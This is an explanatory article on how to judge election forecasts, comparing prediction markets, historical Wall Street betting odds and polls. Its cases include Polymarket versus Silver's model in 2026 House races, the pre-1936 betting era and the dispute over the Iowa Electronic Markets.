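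Presidential elections are too rare to show quickly which forecaster is better. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculate that a forecaster who calls 75% of them correctly needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. They also calculate that a forecaster who knew the favourite's true chance was always 89% would need 2,588 years to be reliably ahead of a rival who said 85%. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, point out that when calibration is this hard to check, forecasters' incentives can influence how much uncertainty they report.

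Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, replies that a variety of statistical methods give an answer much sooner, and that forecasts which have survived many elections are probably informative. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. By Grimmer and colleagues' figures, seven elections are enough to tell the oracle from the coin-flipper. A very bad forecaster can therefore be identified fairly quickly. It takes millennia only to separate forecasters of similar accuracy, as a market and a good model usually are.

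### Polymarket and Silver's model in 415 House races

Elections to the House of Representatives provide 435 contests on one day, which makes them a much better test. *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) uses them to compare Polymarket's prices with FLIPR, the model of election forecaster Nate Silver. FLIPR combines polls, other indicators such as fundraising, and race raters' judgements.

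The comparison follows most of the rules above. Both forecasts give the probability of a Democratic win in the same district as of the day before the election. McClure counted every race that had a called winner by 13 November and a forecast from both the market and the model. This left out 20 seats. Polymarket had no prices for four of them, and the other 16 were still uncalled ten days after the vote, so they were probably among the closest races, where a market and a model have the most room to differ.

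Polymarket's Brier score was 0.0249 and FLIPR's was 0.0285. Both are low mainly because most House seats are safe for one party, so they can't be compared with scores for competitive Senate races. A common remedy is the Brier skill score, which measures how much a forecast improves on a reference forecast for the same contests. With FLIPR as the reference, Polymarket's improvement is 13%.

The gap of 0.0036 is what would appear if the market had every probability exactly right and the model were off by 6 percentage points in every district. Most of the actual gap must come from 126 of the 415 districts, because in the other 289 the two scores were within 0.001 of each other. Added up over all the districts, the gap is only 1.5 units of squared error. A Democratic win that the market gave a 70% chance and the model gave a 30% chance contributes 0.4. Four such races would produce the entire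 gap, and the 16 or so uncalled seats could have changed it noticeably.

McClure used the paired bootstrap to estimate how much of the gap could be luck. The method is like drawing from a bag of 415 slips, each with one district's score gap written on it. The analyst draws a slip, notes the number, puts the slip back and repeats until there are 415 numbers. Some districts will turn up twice or more and others not at all. The average of those numbers is the gap that a slightly different set of districts might have given. The method is "paired" because each gap compares the two forecasters on the same district, so a difficult district counts for both.

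McClure had a computer do this 100,000 times. The standard deviation of the averages, 0.00237, is the estimated standard error, so the observed gap is about 1.5 standard errors from zero. If the two forecasters were equally good and the districts independent, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in eight. McClure concludes that Polymarket had an advantage in these circumstances, though not a decisive one, and he doesn't claim that it is better in general. Other scorings of the same midterms, with different races or dates, put models ahead.

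### When the races swing together

The bootstrap treats each district as independent evidence, but districts tend to swing together, so its standard errors can be misleadingly small. In an invented example, two elections each have 100 close House races, and in every race the market gives the Democrat a 60% chance and the model gives 50%. In the first year the country swings to the Democrats, who win 80 of the races. The market's Brier advantage is 0.05 and the bootstrap standard error is 0.008, so the market appears to lead by about six standard errors. In the second year the country swings the other way, the Democrats win 40, and the model leads by 0.03, or about three standard errors.

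Each election looks conclusive on its own, but the two point in opposite directions. Over both years, the Democrats won 60% of the races, which matched the market's forecast. It is a mistake to treat 100 results as independent evidence when they moved together mostly because of one national swing.

The polls underestimated the Democrats in 2026. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) reports that the polling averages in Silver's newsletter had them winning the national House vote by nine points. A week after the election, with more than 116 million votes counted, they led by 13.5 points (Political Wire, *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote*, 2026). Democrats also beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, according to Morris's *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026).

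FLIPR allows for correlated errors between races. According to the newsletter Silver Bulletin, each of its 40,000 simulations includes a national error that moves every race by roughly the same amount, plus errors that affect a single state, a single race or places with similar voters. The newsletter adds that races are less correlated in midterms than in presidential years, so the problem is milder here than for a presidential forecast of 50 states.

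Grimmer and colleagues give a formula that shows how much correlation matters. They derived it for the hit rate, but it applies equally to an average score gap:

variance = σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ (N × T) + σ²ρ ÷ T

Here σ² is the variance for one race, N is the number of races in each election, T is the number of elections and ρ is the correlation between any two races in the same election. Adding races shrinks the first term but not the second, which falls only with more elections. With 415 races and one election, a ρ of 0.01 would more than double McClure's standard error, to about 0.0054. The market's lead would drop from 1.5 standard errors to 0.7, and the 415 races would carry about as much information as 81 independent ones.

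The relevant ρ is the correlation between score gaps, and nobody knows it for 2026. If the market leaned further toward the Democrats than FLIPR in some districts and less far in others, a national swing would help it in the first group and hurt it in the second, largely canceling out. If it leaned the same way almost everywhere, its lead could come largely from one correct guess about the national mood.

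McClure's map shows clustering. The three districts with the largest differences are all in North Carolina, where, by Morris's count, the Senate polls were off by about nine points. Those three results may well reflect a single judgement about the state. Resampling whole states instead of single districts would allow for that, but it would still treat the national swing as if it had happened many times.

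## Election betting before and after the first scientific polls

A single election can't show whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky, so it helps to have prices from many elections. The longest series comes from Wall Street betting. For most of its history, there were no scientific polls for bettors to copy. Bettors had such polls from 1936, so the periods before and after can be compared.

### How Wall Street took bets

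In the late 1860s and the 1870s, New Yorkers bet on elections in pool rooms. Each bettor bought shares in a common pot, and nobody knew the final odds until the betting closed. In 1876, bettors wagered $4 million on the contest between Rutherford Hayes and Samuel Tilden, and the parties accused each other of manufacturing votes. According to Rhode and Strumpf, John Morrissey, the leading pool-seller and an active Democrat, cancelled his pools and returned the stakes minus his commission. Many customers were unhappy, and the state legislature soon outlawed pool-selling.

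When betting revived in the mid-1880s, it looked more like trading in winner-take-all contracts. Two bettors agreed on odds, and a betting commissioner held both stakes until the result was known, then paid the winner and kept 5% of the winnings. At odds of 2 to 1 on the favourite, the favourite's backer might stake $2,000 against $1,000, equivalent to paying 67 cents for a contract worth $1 if the favourite won. A commissioner who trusted both bettors would accept signed notes instead of cash. The best-known commissioner, Charles Mahoney, worked until 1910 at the Hoffman House, a hotel popular with Democrats. Republicans used the Fifth Avenue Hotel nearby. In the financial district, brokers called out bid and ask odds "as if trading securities", as Rhode and Strumpf put it (quoted in The Economist's *Betting markets are useful when politics is chaotic*, 2024).

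Commissioners also learned to write clearer terms. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, describe how later contracts depended on who took office and paid out only after one side conceded. In 1888 Grover Cleveland won the popular vote but Benjamin Harrison won the Electoral College, and commissioners paid Harrison's backers without a dispute.

Newspapers brought the odds to a wide public. Rhode and Strumpf, quoted by the Colorado radio station KUNC (2012), found that the New York Times, Sun and World printed odds almost daily from early October to election day in five presidential races between 1896 and 1924. Big newspapers ran them on the front page, according to Connecticut Public (2015).

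Around 1900, newspapers also printed bettors' names and stakes, which were often thousands of dollars each. Rhode and Strumpf found 72 of these bettors in the 1900 census. Bankers and brokers made up 44% of them, compared with 0.6% of the city's working men, and government officials made up 5.6%, compared with 0.4%. None had a blue-collar job. The 72 aren't a random sample, since some names were too common to trace and newspapers mentioned some bettors far more often than others. Still, the people betting large sums were clearly very different from the electorate.

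Betting peaked in 1916, when Woodrow Wilson ran for re-election against Charles Evans Hughes. New Yorkers wagered about $10 million, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Good Authority's *Political Markets, 1868-1940* (2008) puts the record for one election at over $165 million in 2002 dollars, and reports that election betting at times dominated trading on Wall Street's stock exchanges. These totals come from newspapers, and most count the money that changed hands, not the amount staked. As governor of New York, Hughes had signed a 1908 law against professional bookmaking that depressed election betting for several years.

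Bettors could follow the newspapers, the parties' own counts of their supporters, and early elections for other offices in a few states. The most famous of these was Maine's, held in September. Republicans who won the governorship there normally did so by 15,000 to 20,000 votes, so a margin of about 50,000 in 1896 was good news for the party. Bettors in New York who knew their state's politics well could also judge the national result better, because the state held nearly a fifth of the electoral votes needed to become president. In 1880, 1884 and 1888, the loser would have won if he had carried New York.

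### Eleven winners out of twelve

*Historical Presidential Betting Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2004) collects odds and betting volumes for 1868 to 1940 from several thousand newspaper articles. In the 15 elections from 1884 to 1940, the mid-October favourite won 11 times and lost once. In the other three races, from 1884 to 1892, the odds were near even. Rhode and Strumpf conclude that the market did "a remarkable job" and found that the odds on individual states were also accurate.

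Hughes was the favourite who lost. He carried New York, as bettors expected, and that should have been enough. But he lost California by fewer than 4,000 votes, and its 13 electoral votes would have made him president. Bettors in New York had little special knowledge of California. Even so, Hughes was only a narrow favourite, so such a close loss is hardly evidence that the odds were wrong.

The betting favourite won 11 of the 12 elections, a record that someone flipping a coin would match or beat only about once in 315 tries. But always picking the party that already held the White House would have been right in eight of them. Seven of the 12 winners led by more than 14 points in the popular vote. In the five closer races the favourite won four, and a coin-flipper would get at least four out of five nearly a fifth of the time. It isn't quite fair to set the landslides aside, since nobody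 knew in October how large they would be, but they do make the hit rate weak evidence of skill.

Economists use a stricter test, calling a market efficient if no one could have improved on its odds with information that was already public. In 2004, Rhode and Strumpf judged the election betting market "fairly efficient", even though bettors had limited information and some people actively tried to manipulate the odds.

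In their 2006 paper, Rhode and Strumpf used 3,701 daily odds from 15 newspapers, covering 16 presidential elections, 22 races for governor of New York and 14 for mayor of New York City. They first used each candidate's party and whether he was the incumbent to explain who won. They then added the odds and measured how much the fit improved, on a scale from 0 (no explanatory power) to 1 (perfect).

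| Race | Party and incumbency | With the odds added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Governor | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Mayor | 0.14 | 0.82 |

The odds clearly contained a lot of information. The high figure for mayors suggests that New York's bettors knew their own city best, though that explains the figure for governors less well.

In all three kinds of race, party and incumbency helped predict results even after accounting for the odds. In a fully efficient market they would not have, because bettors would already have taken them into account. But the presidential test has 1,808 quotes from only 16 elections, so its evidence of inefficiency is weaker than the number of quotes suggests.

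The odds also understated favourites' chances and overstated those of longshots. Candidates priced above 70 cents almost always won, and those priced below 30 cents almost always lost. This favourite-longshot bias also appears in modern political markets. A bettor who bought the favourite at every quote in the last 90 days would have made an average of 5.6 cents per $1 contract after commission. The average profit was 3.6 cents in presidential races and 13.6 cents in mayoral races.

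Strumpf (2008), in *The (Surprisingly) Long History of Political Stock Markets*, notes that prices tended to move quickly toward the favourite in the last few weeks, and suggests this was because less time was left for a surprise. That explains why the price of a favourite who avoids trouble rises, but not why favourites' prices would rise on average. If the October prices had been right, falls for the favourites who ran into trouble would have cancelled out the gains. A consistent rise therefore means either that the earlier prices were too low or that these favourites were lucky.

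### Canvasses, straw votes and the Literary Digest

Newspapers were the most visible alternative to betting odds as a source of forecasts, and many openly supported a party. After the Maine result in September 1896, the Republican New York Tribune declared the election over. A week earlier, the Democratic New York Journal had celebrated a majority of 60,000 in Arkansas. Thies (2017), in *The Chicago Record Poll and the Election of 1896*, doubts that either result was informative, because everyone already expected Republicans to win the Northeast and Democrats to win the South.

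Professional gamblers also gave opinions. Thomas Snell of Illinois had reportedly won $400,000 on national elections over 40 years without losing a bet on a presidential race. In mid-October 1896 he told a newspaper he felt "in my bones" that the Democrat, William Jennings Bryan, would win. By then the odds strongly favoured the Republican, William McKinley, who did win. Thies suspects that Snell may have been trying to lure Bryan's supporters into bad bets. Snell also said he wouldn't bet much until he knew more about the labour vote.

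Parties canvassed voters, but the figures they released were propaganda. Straw polls were a little more systematic. Reporters counted preferences on trains, in factories and at public gatherings, and by mid-October 1896 their counts averaged about four to one for McKinley. Many of the counts took place at work, where employers could influence the answers. At the Elgin Watch Company, a superintendent reported overwhelming support for McKinley, but a Democratic newspaper insisted that the real count was 486 for Bryan and 244 for McKinley.

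The Chicago Record ran the most ambitious straw poll of 1896. It sent postcards to every registered voter in Chicago and neighbouring Cicero. It also distributed cards in the rest of Illinois and 11 other states, enough for 10% of the people who had voted in 1892. About 240,000 people replied, roughly 30% of recipients. The replies indicated easy victories for McKinley in ten of the 12 states, including Bryan's home state, Nebraska. But Bryan won four of the 12, and McKinley's margins in the others were much smaller than the poll had suggested.

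The main problem was that Bryan's supporters were less likely to send back their cards, a form of nonresponse bias. The newspaper noticed that fewer people had replied in Democratic counties and consulted a statistician at the University of Chicago. It then adjusted the results as if every county in a state had replied at the same rate. This may have been the first attempt to correct a poll for nonresponse, but it barely helped.

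An invented example shows why. Two counties have the same number of voters, and one is 60% Democratic and the other 40%, so Democrats make up 50% of all voters. Democrats return 20% of their cards and Republicans return 40%. The counties' response rates are similar, at 28% and 32%, because each county has many voters from both parties. Democrats make up only 33% of the replies, and giving the counties equal weight, as the Chicago Record did, raises that only to 34%. Thies instead used the differences between counties to estimate each party's response rate, and found that a proper correction would have produced reasonable forecasts.

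One survey from 1896 did very well without any correction. The New York Life Insurance Company asked 32,000 correspondents who would win their state, and the New York Herald published the results in mid-September. A state counted as certain if more than 85% of its correspondents named the same candidate, probable if 65% to 85% did, and a toss-up otherwise. Every certain or probable state went as predicted, and the nine toss-ups split five to four. The insurer had asked local observers the same question bettors were trying to answer, in effect producing an early set of race ratings. Bettors could read the results, so the survey may partly explain why the odds in October were accurate.

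By the 1920s the best-known straw poll was the Literary Digest's. The magazine mailed ballots to millions of people listed in telephone directories and car registrations, and it correctly predicted all five presidential elections from 1916 to 1932. The mid-October favourite in Wall Street betting won four of the five. The Digest's survey was badly designed, but four landslides in a row helped it pick more winners than the betting market.

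In 1936 the Literary Digest forecast a victory for the Republican, Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. Its poll drew heavily on people with a telephone or a car, who weren't typical voters in the Depression, and it also suffered from nonresponse bias. Wall Street's odds favoured Roosevelt. George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley also found him ahead in three new polls, which used much smaller, scientific samples. These polls were much stronger competition for the betting markets than the Digest had been.

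### What prices added once there were polls

A candidate heading for a landslide should have a higher betting price than one heading for a narrow win. *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) tested how well prices forecast the size of the vote. Erikson and Wlezien had argued in 2008 that properly adjusted polls beat the modern Iowa market, and they wanted a longer record.

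They used the last available price before each of 30 presidential elections. Fourteen of these, from 1880 to 1932, came before scientific polling. The other 16 ran from 1936 to 2008, leaving out 1964, 1968 and 1972, for which they had no prices. The prices came from Wall Street up to 1960, then from London bookmakers, and from online markets starting in 1992. For polls, they averaged the Democratic share of the two-party vote in surveys from the final week.

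A price can't rise above $1, so a candidate heading for 65% of the vote may cost only a few cents more than one heading for 62%. To straighten out this relationship, Erikson and Wlezien used the logarithm of the odds, ln(price ÷ (1 − price)). It is 0 at 50 cents, 1.1 at 75 cents and 2.9 at 95 cents. They then found the straight line that best related it to the result. For the years before polling, it was:

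Democratic share of the vote = 51.09 + 4.75 × ln(price ÷ (1 − price))

If a contract on the Democrat cost 75 cents, the formula gives him 56.3% of the vote. Erikson and Wlezien fitted separate lines for the later prices and for the polls. The table shows the root mean squared error of each, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Forecast | Period | Elections | Typical error, in points of vote share |
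| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices, before polls | 1880–1932 | 14 | 2.30 |
| Prices | 1936–2008 | 16 | 4.36 |
| Polls | 1936–2008 | 19 | 2.72 |
| Prices | 1952–2008 | 12 | 2.30 |
| Polls | 1952–2008 | 15 | 1.39 |

The paper's most surprising result, shown in the first two rows, is that prices were far better predictors in the years without polls, and even did slightly better than the polls of 1936 to 2008. The previous election's result explained nothing further about these early prices, so bettors weren't just assuming that each election would resemble the last one.

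Bettors' confidence stayed about the same across the two periods. On average, a Democrat who went on to win 55% of the vote had traded at about 72 cents in the early period and 70 cents in the later one. But later prices were scattered much more widely around that average, and the correlation between prices and the vote fell from 0.96 to 0.65.

But the deterioration comes almost entirely from four elections. Without 1936, 1940, 1944 and 1948, the error in prices falls to 2.30 points, the same as before polling, and the total squared error drops by about four-fifths. Polls in those years were still poor. In 1936 bettors had to choose between Gallup, who considerably underestimated Roosevelt, and the Digest, which had him losing, and their prices showed uncertainty about a race he won in a landslide. After 1948, prices improved as the polls did. The evidence therefore shows that markets did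 badly while polls were new and unreliable, not that polls make markets worse in general.

All five rows also call for caution, because Erikson and Wlezien fitted each line to the same elections they used to measure its error. Nobody in 1896 could have known the fitted values of 51.09 and 4.75, so a real forecaster would have done somewhat worse than 2.30 points. This affects the comparison less than the individual figures, because the polls had the same advantage.

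Erikson and Wlezien tested whether betting prices help predict the vote once the polls are known, using one equation that included both. From 1936 to 2008, candidates with higher prices did slightly worse than candidates with the same poll results but lower prices, though the effect was not statistically significant. Prices were also more closely correlated with the polls (0.86) than with the vote (0.65).

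For 1952 to 2008, a candidate priced at 75 cents is estimated to get only about 0.1 points more of the vote than one priced at 50 cents with the same polls. Erikson and Wlezien conclude that prices add nothing beyond the polls, but with 12 elections the estimate is very imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from 1.5 points less to 1.7 points more. Since the polls' typical error in those years was 1.4 points, a gain of 1.7 would be valuable. It would be safer to conclude that any contribution from prices was too small to detect in 12 elections.

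The test is also hard for markets, as Erikson and Wlezien acknowledge. On the last day of a campaign, a good poll contains most of what anyone can know about the vote. Traders have more chance to improve on the polls months earlier, when polls are poor predictors of the result, but most of these elections have no early prices to test. Winner-take-all bettors also weren't trying to predict the vote share.

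### Bettors and pollsters in 1948

In 1948 bettors made the Republican Thomas Dewey a strong favourite to beat President Harry Truman, at a final price of 89 cents, but Truman won. One upset does little to prove that the price was wrong, but bettors and pollsters seem to have made the same mistake.

Gallup's last poll had Dewey ahead by 5 points. Bettors who relied on that poll and gave Dewey an 89% chance were assuming, by the first section's formula for turning a lead into a probability, that such a lead is typically off by about 4 points. Truman won by 4.5 points, so the poll's lead was off by 9.5 points, more than twice the error they had assumed.

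The polls had weaknesses that a sceptical bettor might have noticed. Pollsters had stopped interviewing about two weeks before the election, so they missed any late movement toward Truman. They also used quotas, which told interviewers how many people of each type to find but let them choose the individuals. Thies explains that the samples had too many people on higher incomes. Anyone who suspected this could have bought Truman at 11 cents and made a ninefold return, but too few people did so to move the price much.

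Dewey was leading in the polls and trading at 89 cents, but the price depended so heavily on the polls that the two were closer to one source than two. A voter might have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation, and the same problem can arise whenever a market and a polling average favor the same candidate.

It is less clear that polls caused bettors to stop looking for other information. By 1948 the organised market had mostly disappeared, and the remaining bettors had less money and attracted less attention than those of 1916. Polls arrived and the market shrank at about the same time, so Erikson and Wlezien's data can't separate the effects of the two. Bettors in a busy Wall Street market might have given Truman better odds, or they might have trusted Gallup too.

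### Why organised betting faded

Rhode and Strumpf searched the New York Times for articles about polls and betting in each presidential election year. The table shows how many they found for three of their search terms.

| Year | Gallup poll | Literary Digest poll | Wall Street betting odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1924 | 0 | 28 | 47 |
| 1928 | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| 1932 | 0 | 142 | 10 |
| 1936 | 2 | 116 | 10 |
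| 1940 | 81 | 5 | 3 |
| 1944 | 66 | 5 | 2 |
| 1948 | 20 | 6 | 0 |

Gallup offered newspapers frequent figures that didn't raise the moral objections to gambling, and editors who had printed the betting odds for lack of anything better began to print his polls. Rhode and Strumpf count this among the main reasons for the market's decline. But coverage of the odds had already fallen by more than three-quarters between 1924 and 1928, and Gallup didn't found his institute until 1935. In May 1924 the New York Stock Exchange and the Curb Market both passed rules against election gambling by their members, to distinguish investment from betting on horses and prize fights. The Literary Digest's poll was also competing with the odds for newspaper space by then.

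New York also legalised betting on horse races in 1939, so gamblers could bet several times a day at the track instead of once or twice a year on an election. Mayor Fiorello La Guardia's police raided brokers' offices in a campaign against illegal gambling. One leading commissioner, John Doyle, retired and then died, and another, known as Sam Boston, left the business after gangsters killed a close associate. High wartime taxes left Wall Street with less money to bet. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic organisation, which regularly bet on its own candidates, went bankrupt in 1943. By 1944 it was hard to find a betting commissioner in the financial district.

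Election betting declined because polls gave newspapers a substitute for the odds, and because legal restrictions and competition from racetracks took away much of the betting. The decline was not due to the odds becoming worse at forecasting elections.

Forecasters today are in much the same position as the bettors of 1896 when nobody has polled a primary or a race for mayor, or when the only poll came from one of the campaigns. The best starting point is then the market price, provided many people are betting substantial sums. A strong favourite's chance is probably slightly higher than the price implies. A survey open to anyone who wants to answer deserves very little weight, even if it has 240,000 replies. Asking a range of well-informed local people who they think will win, as New York Life did, would be more useful. If several good polls come out in the final week, they should replace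 the market price as the starting point, and the market's agreement with them should add little confidence.

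## Markets against individual polls: the Iowa Electronic Markets and the dispute over them

Erikson and Wlezien's long series compares prices with polls only at the end of each campaign, when polls are most accurate. Researchers studied the earlier months using the Iowa Electronic Markets, which have recorded daily prices well ahead of every presidential election since 1988. By 2008, two teams had drawn opposite conclusions from these prices.

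### A small market run as an experiment

The Iowa exchange was much smaller than the Wall Street betting market of 1916. In 1988 only members of the University of Iowa could trade, and 155 of them did. The exchange later admitted people from around the world, but each trader could still invest only between $5 and $500. Trading in the entire vote-share market on the 1996 election totaled $3,628. In its last week, 41 people traded contracts worth $312.

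These traders would make a poor polling sample. In 2000, three-quarters of them were men, and a fifth lived in Iowa, which had 1% of the country's population. They were typically young, white, well educated and from high-income families. A pollster would have to correct for all of this, but a vote-share contract pays according to how everyone votes, so traders profit by correctly predicting how other people will vote. The experiment tests whether a few hundred unrepresentative people with small stakes can forecast an election more accurately than a poll that asks a representative sample how they intend to vote.

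### Iowa prices against 964 polls

Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, collected every national poll they could find for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They paired each poll with the vote-share price at midnight on the poll's last day of interviewing, so traders couldn't have seen its results. They converted the poll and the price to shares of the two-party vote and checked which was closer to the election result, counting ties in the polls' favour. Some pollsters publish daily results from a rolling sample, with most respondents carried over from the day before, so Berg, Nelson and Rietz kept only the reports from these pollsters whose samples didn't overlap.

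The market was closer than 709 of the 964 polls, or 74%.

| Days before the election | Polls | Market closer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 100 | 360 | 74% |
| 66 to 100 | 131 | 84% |
| 32 to 65 | 173 | 68% |
| 6 to 31 | 222 | 73% |
| Last 5 | 78 | 68% |

More than 100 days before the vote, the market forecast better than the polls in all five elections. It did best between 66 and 100 days before, when seven of the ten party conventions took place. A party usually rises in the polls during its convention and then falls back, and Iowa's prices hardly moved with these bounces.

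The market's advantage was large as well as frequent. Polls missed a candidate's vote share by an average of 3.37 percentage points, while the matching market prices missed by 1.82. More than 100 days before the election, the average errors were 4.49 and 2.65 points. In the last five days they were 1.62 and 1.11, a difference of only half a point.

Berg and colleagues treat the 964 polls as independent when they calculate statistical significance, but the polls come from only five elections. In 1996 the market beat 87% of the polls, but this may be mostly because the polls shared one error about Bill Clinton's support.

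They also compared the market with a moving average of five polls, and the market's overall success rate fell only slightly, to 71%. But the effect of averaging varied greatly between elections. In the last month of the 2004 campaign, the market beat 64 of 97 individual polls but only 40 of 97 averages. In the last month of 1996, it beat the average 57 times out of 58. The main problem with the polls seems to have been noise in 2004 and a shared error in 1996.

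### Damping an early lead

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accepted these figures but rejected the comparison, because a poll in May records current preferences while a market price in May forecasts the November result. If the president leads 60% to 40% in a May poll and the market predicts he will win 55% of the vote, the market will probably be closer, because large early leads usually shrink. Anyone who knows the history of polling could make the same adjustment without a market. One of the two repeated the objection in Undark (2026), calling it "kind of funny" to compare "a forecasting device with a preference-registering device".

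The simplest adjustment is damping, which moves a candidate's share of the two-party vote toward 50%:

damped share = 50 + (poll share − 50) × (1 − d)

The damping factor, d, is the fraction of the lead to remove. *Damped polls outperform prediction markets*, a post on Midas Oracle, a blog about these markets, gives an example in which a candidate has 46.1% in a polling average and d is 0.17. Multiplying the candidate's 3.9-point gap below 50% by 1 − d, or 0.83, leaves 3.2 points, so the damped share is about 46.8%. The candidate's deficit falls from 7.8 points to about 6.5. The factor comes from the political scientist James Campbell, who estimated how much leads had faded in the elections from 1948 to 2004. It is larger when the election is further away.

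Erikson and Wlezien estimated their own corrections, one for each of the last 200 days of a campaign, by fitting a line to past elections:

V = α + β × P

P is the share of the president's party in the latest polls, minus 50, and V is its share of the actual vote, minus 50. The slope, β, damps the poll lead and equals 1 − d. It was below 0.4 at 200 days before the election and about 0.8 on election eve. With α at zero, a 60% share in the polls therefore becomes a forecast of at most 54% in the spring and about 58% on election eve. The constant, α, was generally positive, especially in summer, because it corrects for early polls, which tended to understate support for the party in power.

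The table shows the average error in vote share, in percentage points, for the latest poll, with and without this correction, and for the Iowa price on the same days.

| Election | Latest poll, raw | Latest poll, corrected | Iowa price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 5.55 | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| 1992 | 7.06 | 4.21 | 5.68 |
| 1996 | 5.32 | 1.76 | 1.01 |
| 2000 | 3.08 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 2004 | 1.52 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
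| All days | 4.46 | 2.13 | 2.41 |

The correction removed more than half of the polls' error and put them slightly ahead of the market, which was closer on 45% of days. When Erikson and Wlezien averaged a week of corrected polls, the polls' error fell to 1.7 points, and the market was closer on only 37% of days. (The market's error is larger here than in the other study mainly because every day counts equally. Berg and colleagues counted every poll equally, which gave most weight to 2004, when there were many polls and the market did well.)

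The correction also changes when the market beats the polls. Iowa's prices had a large advantage over raw polls more than 100 days before the election. Compared with the latest corrected poll, they were closer to the result on only 17% to 32% of days between four and seven months before the election, but on 64% of days in the last month. Most of the market's early success therefore came from discounting poll leads, which anyone could have done.

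Prices could still be useful if they contained information missing from the polls. Erikson and Wlezien tested whether the result fell on the same side of the corrected polls as the price. With a week's average of polls, it did 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Prices did not predict changes in the polls either. Over the following week, the polls moved toward the market's position only 50.1% of the time. In 1992, information from outside the polls may even have misled traders. An economic model with a very good record was predicting an easy win for George H. W. Bush, and the market overestimated him until the last days of the campaign.

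### The winner-take-all contracts

The polls' advantage looks much larger against Iowa's winner-take-all contracts, which began in 1992 and pay out based on the popular vote. Erikson and Wlezien used the formula in the first section to turn each corrected poll into a probability, dividing the projected lead by its likely error. Over four elections, this probability was closer to the outcome than the market price on 87% of days. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.26 for the polls and 0.41 for the market.

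The average gap is a mean absolute error. Both it and the count of days reward exaggerated probabilities, so a Brier score would have been a fairer test. If a candidate's true chance is 70%, then in seven elections out of ten, polls that imply 90% will be closer to the outcome than a market at 70%. Iowa's winner-take-all prices stayed near 50 cents for much of the spring whatever the polls implied, and most of the leaders went on to win the popular vote.

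Trading profits don't have this flaw. A trader who bought one contract a day on whichever candidate the polls showed to be underpriced would have made 15%. With 87% of the contracts paying $1, that return implies an average cost of about 76 cents. But in each of the four elections, most of the contracts bought were for the eventual winner. If the true chance had been 76% each time, four wins in a row would happen about one time in three. The contracts may well have been underpriced, but four elections are too few to establish it. The same strategy in vote-share contracts would have earned only 1.4%, because those prices were much closer to the corrected polls.

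### Wolfers's reply

The economist Justin Wolfers answered Erikson in an exchange that Gelman published on his blog before the 2008 election. Wolfers thought four elections were too few to show whether markets or corrected polls forecast better, and that corrected polls and prices were "pretty darn close". He also thought the result explained how markets succeed, because traders read the polls, discount them sensibly and arrive at a price that other people can use without making the corrections themselves. Gelman partly agreed, but objected to the slogan that markets beat polls, since most of the difference comes from treating polls as forecasts.

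This is a good defence of the market as a convenience, but a weaker one of the idea that its prices contain information that polls lack. Wolfers's best example of such information was Fred Thompson, who was still polling moderately well for the 2008 Republican nomination when traders gave him little chance. Erikson replied that his claim concerned the election-year campaign, not early primary polls, which are volatile and partly measure name recognition. Both can be right, and the market is likely to add more in a primary, where past polls are a poor guide to how much of a lead will last.

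A forecaster could have calculated the numbers in Erikson and Wlezien's correction at the time. For 1988 they used only the nine elections from 1952 to 1984, and they added each later election only after it had happened. But they chose the method after seeing all five results, and another method might have done less well. Berg and colleagues said they used raw polls partly because forecasters didn't agree on how to adjust them. Campbell fitted his formula to elections up to 2004, so it could provide a fair forecast for 2008 but not a fair test on the elections from 1988 to 2004.

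The record is also short, at only five elections. With weekly averages, the corrected polls beat the vote-share market in four of them. Panos Ipeirotis, commenting on the Midas Oracle post, pointed out that luck alone would produce a result like that nearly a fifth of the time. He added that traders could read the paper and start correcting polls the same way. The yearly figures are consistent with traders having learned. From 1996 to 2004 the market's error averaged 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the latest corrected poll, so the polls' overall lead in the table comes from 1988 and 1992.

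### Should prices be corrected too?

If polls are corrected based on their history, it seems fair to correct prices too, and Erikson and Wlezien tried this with the vote-share market. There were no earlier Iowa elections to learn from in 1988, so they corrected each year's prices using the other four elections, including later ones. The corrected prices did worse than the raw ones, beating the corrected polls on 36% of days instead of 45%. This mostly shows that four elections are too few to estimate a correction, not that prices don't need one.

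Erikson and Wolfers agreed more about winner-take-all prices. Erikson thought markets might do at least as well as polls if their prices were adjusted for the favourite-longshot bias. Wolfers, who had found the bias in data on hundreds of political markets, was sure the adjusted prices would do better. They made a friendly bet on a larger test with about 100 state markets from 2004 and 2008. David Rothschild, an economist, later compared corrected polls and prices for the 2008 state races and found that the markets were more accurate.

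### Challengers in state races

Iowa also ran markets on seven races for senator, governor and the House in 1994, all with an incumbent seeking re-election. Gruca and Berg (2007), in *Public Information Bias and Prediction Market Accuracy*, used these markets to test whether traders correct a known error in the polls. Voters who are undecided late in such a race already know the incumbent and haven't been persuaded, so many end up choosing the challenger. Of 181 final polls from 1990 and 1992, 84% understated the challenger's share of the vote by at least four points.

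If traders knew this, their prices should have been much more accurate than polls for challengers and only a little more accurate, if at all, for incumbents, and they were. The market missed the challengers' shares by an average of 2.7 points and the final polls by 7.6, and the market was closer for all nine. For incumbents the errors were 2.5 and 4.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

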